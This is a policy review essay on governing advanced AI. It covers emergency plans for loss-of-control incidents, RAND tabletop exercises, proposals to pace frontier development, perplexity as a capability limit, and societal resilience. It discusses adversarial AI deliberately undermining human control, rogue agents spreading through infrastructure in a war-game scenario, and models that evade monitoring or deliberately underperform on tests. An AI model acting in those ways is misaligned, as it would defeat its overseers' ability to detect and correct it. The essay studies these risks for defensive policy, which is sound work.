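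The pilot also suggests that governments would struggle to improvise. In 62% of ratings for loss-of-control scenarios, raters judged that the government would need a response it could not arrange in time, compared with 36% for cyberattacks, where governments already have institutions that can help. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 response capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If that is right, a government with most of those 12 might do little better than one with none. But raters could only mark a capability as necessary or not, so the method probably understates the value of a partial or clumsy response.

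Completing the work would take far more expert time, because rating 65 response capabilities in 28 scenarios requires 1,820 assessments, or 3,640 with two raters. Each assessment covers up to five criteria. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that experts could write their reasoning while language models turn it into scores, provided someone first checks the models against human judgment. Even a complete set of ratings would depend on which scenarios the team included. Every scenario in the pilot fits at least two of the UK government's five futures for 2030, but most fit the fastest one, Take-Off, better than the slowest.

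The paper recommends that governments name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check whether they have working contacts with AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. These recommendations do not depend much on the scores. Governments built such networks after the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic had begun. The UK could add AI scenarios to its National Capabilities Assessment, which tested 23 response capabilities in 2026, but it has not named a body to lead that work across departments.

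### Response plans for loss of control

Loss of control is one of the least familiar emergencies for governments. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found that governments and developers had not agreed on the warning signs of an incident or on when one should trigger an emergency response. Most of the evidence came from developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking.

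The report proposes that governments lead on a shared definition, consider mandatory incident reporting and protect whistleblowers. Developers would write escalation procedures that specify whom to alert and when, practise them regularly, and prepare fast and flexible ways to contain a system. Both would coordinate with AI safety institutes and other countries. California and New York have since introduced duties to report serious incidents within days, but these do not specify when officials should declare an emergency.

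*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) focuses on what happens after people have lost control. It separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". An emergency plan can help only if recovery is possible, so governments have to act before the other incidents occur. For example, they can ensure that people are able to physically shut down energy systems, which would make recovery costly but possible.

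Gruetzemacher then divides recoverable incidents by cause. In an accidental incident, many AI systems might interact too quickly for people to supervise, even though none is working against its operators. In an adversarial incident, an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like trading halts on stock exchanges, for accidental incidents and a planned series of increasingly severe measures for adversarial ones.

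| Severity class | Accidental incident | Adversarial incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic shut-offs and points where a person must approve an action | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and separation of national networks | Network shutdowns, loss of access to computing power and an international response |
| 2 | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic damage |

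In either case, responders would contain the incident and remove its cause before restoring normal services. Otherwise, the incident could start again.

The distinction is useful because a stock exchange can stop trading in seconds only if it has agreed on the rule in advance, whereas ministers would want to approve a power cut themselves. But responders have to know which kind of incident they face. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework and argues that a response should still work when both are poor. That seems optimistic, because officials who mistake a harmless fault for an attack could shut down services people depend on.

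Gruetzemacher also says that governments could introduce circuit-breakers now without losing much political support. This is plausible for an automatic shut-off inside one company, but not for shutdowns across several countries, which would need international agreements and could do serious economic harm. Backup supplies of food, medicine and power would reduce that harm, and the paper argues that leaders would then be more willing to order a shutdown when they needed one.

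### China's emergency system

China has gone further in adding AI to its general emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need monitoring and prevention. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) interprets this as a sign that the authorities take catastrophic AI risks seriously. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

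Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs. Severity levels could give officials a common basis for deciding when to escalate, which Somani and colleagues found missing elsewhere.

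China requires safety assessments before the release of many public AI services, but its rules mainly cover content, discrimination and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues find that measures to reduce catastrophic risk throughout development are still immature. They want regulators to require tests for dangerous capabilities and to make developers adopt if-then commitments like those of Western companies. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already sets "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks.

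These commitments would mostly strengthen prevention and monitoring. Zhang and colleagues compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. China would still need officials who know how to respond when prevention fails. Including AI in a national plan does not provide those officials, just as mentioning SARS did not prepare the UK for COVID-19.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

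An exercise can show whether officials would know what to do. RAND has long used its "Day After" method, in which players respond to a crisis that has just begun. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six runs in 1995 of a fictional conflict that set Iran against the United States and its allies. RAND now applies the method to AGI. Girven, of the RAND team, reported 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. According to the website of RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the total is now in the hundreds.

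A typical exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. They usually act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future and unfolds over two turns. In each turn, an expert briefs the players, who discuss what is happening and recommend a response. Notetakers record which questions divide the group and what the players wish they had.

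*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. It begins when a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

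The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they would have treated it as an act of war and prepared for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan. If AI agents were responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. A government could hardly do both, so an early mistake about the culprit could ruin the response. The players also looked for measures that would be useful no matter who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

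Players in every run wanted to shut down the affected machines, but they doubted the government could do so without shutting down much else. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to reach all the companies that run them. Some players thought civilians should perhaps destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, a scenario about competition that RAND ran six times. Players learn that China's leaders have approved a $200 billion programme to develop AGI within 12 months. Then a leading US company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support. The players must decide whether to believe either claim, and whether the first country to develop AGI would keep a lasting advantage.

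Players who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the US lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Many also suggested investing in AI companies and relaxing energy rules, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or classified data. The exercise showed that a company's unverified claim could push a government towards decisions that are hard to reverse, but it did not settle which approach to China was better.

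Another scenario, Viral Uplift, involves the accidental release of a virus designed with AI, followed by a pandemic and a race to obtain similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants in total. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help in a natural pandemic. They disagreed on whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people trying to misuse them.

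RAND worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had public funding, for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting a government failure and damaging a national asset. In the next turn, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, and the government lost the leverage it had over FlowGPT's developer.

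### Gaps that several exercises found

Different groups of players kept running into similar problems:

| Gap | Where players encountered it |
|---|---|
| No fast, independent way to check technical claims | Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and the European exercises |
| Weak arrangements for working with AI companies | Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and the European exercises |
| No clear threshold for treating an incident as a national crisis | The European exercises |
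| International cooperation too slow to arrange during a crisis | Robot Insurgency and the European exercises |
| Little knowledge of which critical systems were most exposed | Robot Insurgency and the European exercises |

The missing threshold delayed the European officials, because they had to debate whether they were facing a national crisis before they could respond. Somani and colleagues had identified the same gap a year earlier. The repetition makes the finding more credible, but the results are not independent, because RAND was involved in all of this work and used the same method for the exercises.

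For most of these gaps, the responsible body is fairly obvious. A cybersecurity agency could survey exposed systems, and a cabinet office could set the crisis threshold. Independent checks would take longer because governments first need people who can test models and access to those models. A government could make that access a condition of public funding, as some of the European officials' recommendations imply, but it would have to do so before spending the money.

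### Crisis exercises inside AI companies

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article published on 9 October, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were also privately planning for the political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months.

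According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Company executives see no chance of regulation passing now but want to influence what politicians propose after a disaster. They expect Democrats to try to restrict AI quickly but to struggle, because the economy depends on AI investment and anyone can already download many open-weight models.

OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Because most of Curi's account comes from unnamed insiders, it is good evidence that companies are planning for a political crisis but weak evidence of how well they could contain a technical one. Neither the account nor OpenAI's statement describes a joint exercise with the officials who would have to manage the emergency.

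Preparing legislation before a crisis gives people time to find its faults. But if only AI companies have proposals ready when a crisis comes, frightened legislators may adopt rules that suit the companies. One proposal with support from both parties would require a "kill switch" for advanced AI. Experts have questioned whether anyone could turn off all AI systems, and RAND's players had similar doubts about a much narrower shutdown. Congress could ask officials and operators to rehearse a shutdown before it makes the kill switch a legal requirement.

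### How much to trust an exercise

Exercises are good at revealing missing authority, information and contacts. A single run can show that no participant knows who can order a data centre to disconnect. Someone can then find out who has that power, or change the law if nobody does. Plans often hide such problems because the people who write them assume that another department will act.

Exercises are poor evidence of how likely a crisis is, because their designers decide that it will happen. RAND deliberately emphasised loss of control in Robot Insurgency while acknowledging that it was unclear how such a risk might appear. Girven describes the programme's aim as "not prediction but preparedness".

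These exercises cannot show that a response would work. RAND writes both turns in advance, so the attack in Robot Insurgency gets worse whatever the players recommend in the first turn. Players can ask for a secure communications network or a way to counterattack without paying for it, building it or finding out whether it fails. RAND plans to give some future groups better tools, such as a fast way to identify an attacker. Comparing those groups with earlier ones would help show which tools improve decisions, but not which would work in a real attack.

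The choice of players also matters. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts. One run had a single official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. A mixed group may notice more problems, but it cannot show how a real cabinet would behave under public pressure. The European exercises are better evidence on that point because all the players were senior officials, although none of them faced real consequences for their decisions.

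An exercise's usefulness also depends on what people do afterwards. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* includes a timeline of key exercises from 2003 to 2018. Pulse, a British medical magazine, reported the inquiry's conclusion that the UK had failed to learn from earlier exercises and outbreaks. A government that finds a gap should give a named official the money and a deadline to close it, then repeat the exercise to check whether the fix worked.

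The inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, wants the UK to test its pandemic strategy in a national exercise at least every three years. That would be too slow for AI, because in three years time horizons would grow about 35-fold at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, and about 1,000-fold at the recent rate. A two-hour exercise can be repeated every few months with new officials and an updated scenario. The large national exercises can then test whether departments, companies and infrastructure operators are able to carry out the plan.

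## Proposals to slow or pace capability growth

A government that cannot prepare faster could try to slow AI down instead. Proposals range from a two-week wait before a company uses its newest model for research to an international deal that would hold back superintelligence for a decade. Slower growth would give legislators, inspectors and safety researchers more time, but someone has to impose it on companies and countries that would gain by going faster.

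### Plan A and scenario scrutiny

One of the most ambitious proposals is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. It depicts a recommended policy, Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence. According to the launch post (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

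Plan A requires AI developers to publish all their research, so that each country can see what the others are doing and enforce limits. Publication also lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. They then move towards superintelligence slowly and together, and no single company or government controls the only superintelligent systems. The plan relies partly on "mutually assured compute destruction". This term, modelled on nuclear deterrence, implies that each side could destroy the other's AI computing power if the deal collapsed.

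The AI Futures Project thinks companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years. It expects the company that wins a race to have only a small lead and not to use that lead to make its AI safer. It adds that even if that company's AI were aligned, a tiny group would control it for some months and could use it to take over the world.

The group wrote a story because it thinks most AI policy proposals fail what it calls scenario scrutiny. In this test, a writer describes, step by step, a detailed and plausible future in which a policy succeeds. Any step the writer cannot make plausible is a weakness in the policy. For example, if a government orders a six-month pause in large training runs, the writer has to decide what the companies do with their idle chips. Researchers would probably use them for smaller experiments. The companies would then train a better model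 after the pause than they had planned, so the pause would delay AI progress by less than six months.

The UK government's stress tests run a policy through several futures to find where it fails. Scenario scrutiny follows a single path in much more detail, which makes it better at finding missing steps but worse at showing how likely success is. If a plan needs six things to go right and each has an independent 80% chance, the whole plan has a 26% chance of success. Readers of a well-told story can miss this because each step seems reasonable on its own. The AI Futures Project says it is recommending that Plan A be adopted and predicting only the consequences, so the story is not evidence that the two governments would sign.

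The scenario also has four alternatives, Plans S, B, C and D, which represent other ways the United States might respond or fail to respond. Plan S is another international deal to slow development. Under Plan B there is no deal, and the United States develops AI as slowly as it can without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

In a comment on the launch post, Tóth Csaba objects to Plan A's political assumptions. The story seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence that they must manage jointly with China, although politicians usually treat AI and China as separate issues. Csaba also asks why the US government would not take over the AI companies, since a government that believed superintelligence was dangerous enough to need a deal with China would be unlikely to leave it in private hands.

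The second objection is more serious, because Plan A relies on many separate companies to keep power dispersed. If governments nationalised their AI industries, two states might end up controlling nearly everything.

### The case for an off switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that regards human extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence soon, wants governments to be able to stop development altogether. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four courses the world could take and rate the risks of each:

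| Trajectory | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop frontier AI, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races to develop AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
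| Threat of Sabotage | Countries slow one another down by threatening to disrupt AI projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship.

Barnett and Scher think a US National Project would have to keep its lead, avoid a war, align its AI and prevent a power grab by its own leaders, all at once. They doubt the Light-Touch course can last, because governments will want more control as AI gains military value, and because openly released models would help people make biological weapons. Defensive technology might not keep up, since such weapons seem much easier to build than to defend against. The Threat of Sabotage is stable only if countries can monitor and sabotage each other's projects. This is fairly easy while training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but it may become harder.

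An "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for halting AI development on demand. Governments would need to know where specialised chips are, monitor how people use them, and have the authority to restrict dangerous work. A "Halt" is the decision to use that machinery to stop development until researchers have good reason to think it could safely resume, which could take decades.

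The distinction is useful because people who disagree about a halt could still agree to build the switch. Barnett and Scher add that the same monitoring would help against terrorism and other security threats. Their argument resembles Winter and Bullock's case for radical optionality but goes further, since Winter and Bullock deliberately left out broad emergency powers.

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and the low risk of war they assign to a Halt looks optimistic because it assumes that the major powers take part. If one of them refused, the others would have to tolerate its progress or try to disrupt it. Disrupting it would look much like the Threat of Sabotage, which Barnett and Scher rate as carrying a high risk of war. They acknowledge that a Halt would be hard to implement, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy.

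MIRI and the AI Futures Project also seem to differ on secrecy. Barnett and Scher's research agenda for a Halt includes protecting "algorithmic secrets", the methods that make training more efficient, whereas Plan A calls for publishing them. Publishing them would make cheating easier to recognise, but it would also give a secret project everything it needs except chips.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

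On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no safety or security incident had prompted it.

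*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes five elements for a US law: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a much more capable model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version.

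The waiting period is easier to define than a ban on recursive self-improvement. AI companies have used models to write data-filtering code for years, and under a ban, regulators would have to define where such help becomes dangerous. Under a waiting period, they would only have to decide which models are significantly more capable and what counts as capabilities research. People could still disagree about what counts as capabilities research, because a better method for training honest models may also produce more capable ones.

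In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports several of these measures but objects to the strategy behind them. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will spread to its competitors in a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same, and that even its best practices are inadequate. A law would address part of this objection because it would bind everyone. Anthropic's own waiting period is an experiment, and in February the company had already dropped its commitment to pause.

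### OpenAI's evolving limits

The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to preserve human control while companies continue to build smarter AI. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

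In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls limits that a company may pass only after meeting a condition a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since such a limit can still hold a company back. But the condition means little if the company judges for itself whether it has met the requirements, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-6 Astra.

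In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a stronger case for slowing. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Models' written reasoning is becoming a weaker safeguard, partly because they can now do more without writing out their reasoning. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

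### Perplexity as a measure

To set a shared limit, companies need a shared measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each word, the model assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. Over *N* words:

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N]

If a model gives the four words of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gives each word a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

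Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, has an advantage over benchmarks because it can keep improving for a long time without saturating in the same way. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power alone would not account for.

Comparing companies is harder because each can divide text differently into the pieces, called tokens, that its models process. In the example, the first model gives the passage a probability of 1/256. If another model divided the passage into eight tokens and gave it the same overall probability, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, though it would predict the text no better. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a set of technical notes, warns against comparing models with different vocabularies for this reason. Companies could correct for this by measuring probability per character on the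 same text, but they would have to keep that text out of every company's training data.

A low perplexity score also does not guarantee correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a compact model of a common type predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence on which it has very low perplexity but makes a mistake. This matters little for an average over a large body of text, but it is a good reason not to treat perplexity as a test of whether a model is safe or reliable.

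### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The main one is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, give the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models:

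| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore not have restricted OpenAI's work on reasoning models for most of that period. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so loss would be a more informative measure now.

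The second problem Kaplan raises is that companies could game the limit. A company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, giving up almost nothing. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

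Kaplan is right that loss alone would make a poor limit, but Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan suggests adding a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These relate more directly to the dangers a limit is meant to prevent, but they are harder to measure, and a model that can evade monitoring might deliberately do badly on the test. A company could report loss early in a training run and the other measures later. Outside auditors would need to see how the company trains its models, because they could not tell from the loss figure alone whether the company had gamed it.

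### How much time a delay buys

The AI Futures Project has estimated how far each of Anthropic's measures would postpone advanced AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these medians:

| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining one model | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superhuman AI researcher: about 2 weeks; automation of nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
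| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | Superhuman AI researcher: about 2 months; automation of nearly all white-collar work: 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only about 6% of that time because Anthropic's other research continues, and researchers can apply their improved methods when pretraining starts. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every model and weakens the feedback loop in which AI helps build its successor. Even so, each wait postpones the superhuman AI researcher by only about its own length, probably because researchers can keep using the previous model.

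These figures are uncertain. The estimate for the longest wait generously assumes that it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, and Lifland thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. The AI Futures Project's August model also did not predict the pace of progress that the group accepted in November. But the pretraining estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about 15 for the delay to have yielded its full six weeks.

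Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be true, since the delay may do Anthropic considerable commercial harm and still do little to postpone dangerous AI. The delay could also be worthwhile because six more weeks of security work could prevent the theft of a model's weights, a benefit that the estimate does not measure.

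Even the longest waiting period would give governments only about two more months for a two-year programme to hire and equip inspectors. Lifland recommends longer waits and caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research, and argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

### The case against slowing

Amodei believes that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a longer American pause would probably give up the lead. Lifland accepts that the lead is short but wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, the United States would resume slowly under Plan B. This is risky because the pause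 would use up the lead that Plan B depends on, though a fixed end date would limit the loss.

Any agreement also needs verification. Inspectors can find large data centres, but better methods reduce the number of chips a given model needs. If efficiency improved threefold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, a training run that needed 100,000 chips in 2029 would need only about 400 in 2034. A deal that restricted research would slow this trend, though publishing the research might speed it up again. The agreement would also have to last. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, a deal signed in 2029 would have a 57% chance of surviving to 2040.

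Slowing down would delay new medicines and other benefits, and might delay safety research too. Pachocki observes that progress in alignment has usually accompanied progress in AI. Reasoning models, for example, made it possible to monitor a model's written reasoning. He considers defence the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly, because societies will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. This argument supports giving defenders early access to the best existing models more clearly than racing to build the next one, which attackers could eventually get as well.

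Slowing could also concentrate power. OpenAI argues that competition prevents any one company from gaining too much power, and an agreement among today's leaders could keep newcomers out. A global halt would require an authority strong enough to control computing power everywhere, which may be why Barnett and Scher give even their preferred course a medium risk of lock-in. The AI Futures Project responds that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more. Plan A would spread power by helping more companies reach the frontier, but inspectors would then have more companies to check.

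### Whether a crisis would bring agreement

None of the larger proposals is likely to be adopted without a change in politics. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, argued in March 2026 that a crisis could make international coordination possible. Watney similarly notes that domestic legislation often follows a shock.

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise suggests that the outcome of a crisis would depend on whom governments blamed. The United States and China would therefore be more likely to cooperate if they could quickly establish the cause together. Amodei notes that the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a small step in that direction.

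A crisis might make governments willing to agree to a halt within days, but it would not create inspectors, chip registers or tested verification methods. Without these, governments might agree to a halt that nobody could check. MIRI's off switch would therefore have to be largely in place before a crisis.

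## Making society more resilient to AI harms

Even a successful slowdown would leave existing AI systems in place, including open-weight models that nobody can recall. Some researchers therefore want governments to do more to limit the damage a capability can cause once it has spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation and contrasts it with measures that change what developers build or who can use it, such as filters that block dangerous questions.

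Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and adapting to the warming that still happens, for example by building sea walls. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

Controls on AI itself will probably become less practical as training gets cheaper. In 2020 the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A government that wanted to control every model above a fixed level of ability would have to supervise smaller and smaller firms, and eventually perhaps individuals. Such controls also restrict good uses. Removing virology knowledge from a model, for example, makes it less useful to terrorists, but also to students and vaccine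 researchers.

### Three chances to limit a cyberattack

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain of five steps: a developer builds a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation acts on the last three steps. The table applies their framework to an AI-assisted attack on a hospital.

| Step | What happens | Type of measure | Examples |
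|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous use | Criminals use AI to look for a way into the hospital's network | Avoid | Agreements to prosecute attackers across borders; making staff contact details harder to find |
| Initial harm | They break in and disable patient records | Defend | Using AI to find and patch flaws; training staff to spot fake emails; sharing warnings with other hospitals |
| Impact | Patients miss treatment | Remedy | Backup systems, rehearsed repairs and compensation |

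Measures at different steps reinforce one another, because the expected damage is roughly a product:

yearly damage = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose a group of hospitals faces 100 attempted attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each successful attack costs £5 million. The expected damage is £10 million a year. If the hospitals halved all three numbers, it would fall to £1.25 million. But if cheap AI agents also made attempts ten times as common, the damage would be £12.5 million, slightly more than before the hospitals made any improvements.

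Adaptation therefore has to continue as AI improves. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked. They define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. The cycle can be very slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its dangers. It can also start early, as when two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work on protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread.

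### Why institutions may set the pace

Some prominent researchers who doubt that AI will transform society overnight support the idea. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. But they think the effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

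Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two camps. The first expects superintelligence to overcome every practical obstacle. They say it includes many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. The second camp treats existing professions and rules as fixed and tries to make AI fit them. In medicine, the first camp predicts rapid cures for nearly all diseases, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years but ask how to make drug testing faster, for example by doing more of it in computer simulations.

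Alignment is only one part of their broad defence against AI risks. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and want it to become central. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). But *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks. Resilience still seems neglected in practice, though probably no longer as a topic.

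Slow institutions can both reduce and increase the risks from AI. A hospital that takes years to adopt AI agents avoids many accidents with them, but it may also take months to fix a flaw that an attacker can exploit today. Slow adoption is therefore more reassuring about accidents and job losses than about deliberate misuse.

### Resilience as part of national strength

Governments may neglect resilience partly because they see it as a cost. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience could help a country get ahead. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are closely connected, because failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. Companies are now adding AI agents to many such systems. If "normal AI accidents" become common, a country's gain from AI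 will be the benefits minus the harm from accidents, added up over many years.

Jackson illustrates this with a country that gets advanced AI later than the leader but suffers 5% lower costs from incidents. In two of Jackson's four scenarios, costs are close to the benefits, and the late starter eventually overtakes the leader. The size of the costs matters a great deal. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and the leader starts five years earlier:

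| Leader's yearly cost from incidents | Leader's yearly gain | Late starter's yearly gain | Time the late starter needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 4 | 8.8 | About 4 years |
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 400 years |

Jackson acknowledges that incidents so far have been fairly cheap, so the second row is closer to current experience. The resilience measures also have to cost less than they save, and they save 4.8 a year in the first row but only 1 in the second. Resilience is therefore better understood as insurance against a future with many expensive accidents than as a reliable way to win a race. Jackson similarly writes that resilience matters more as AI risk becomes more severe and spreads more easily.

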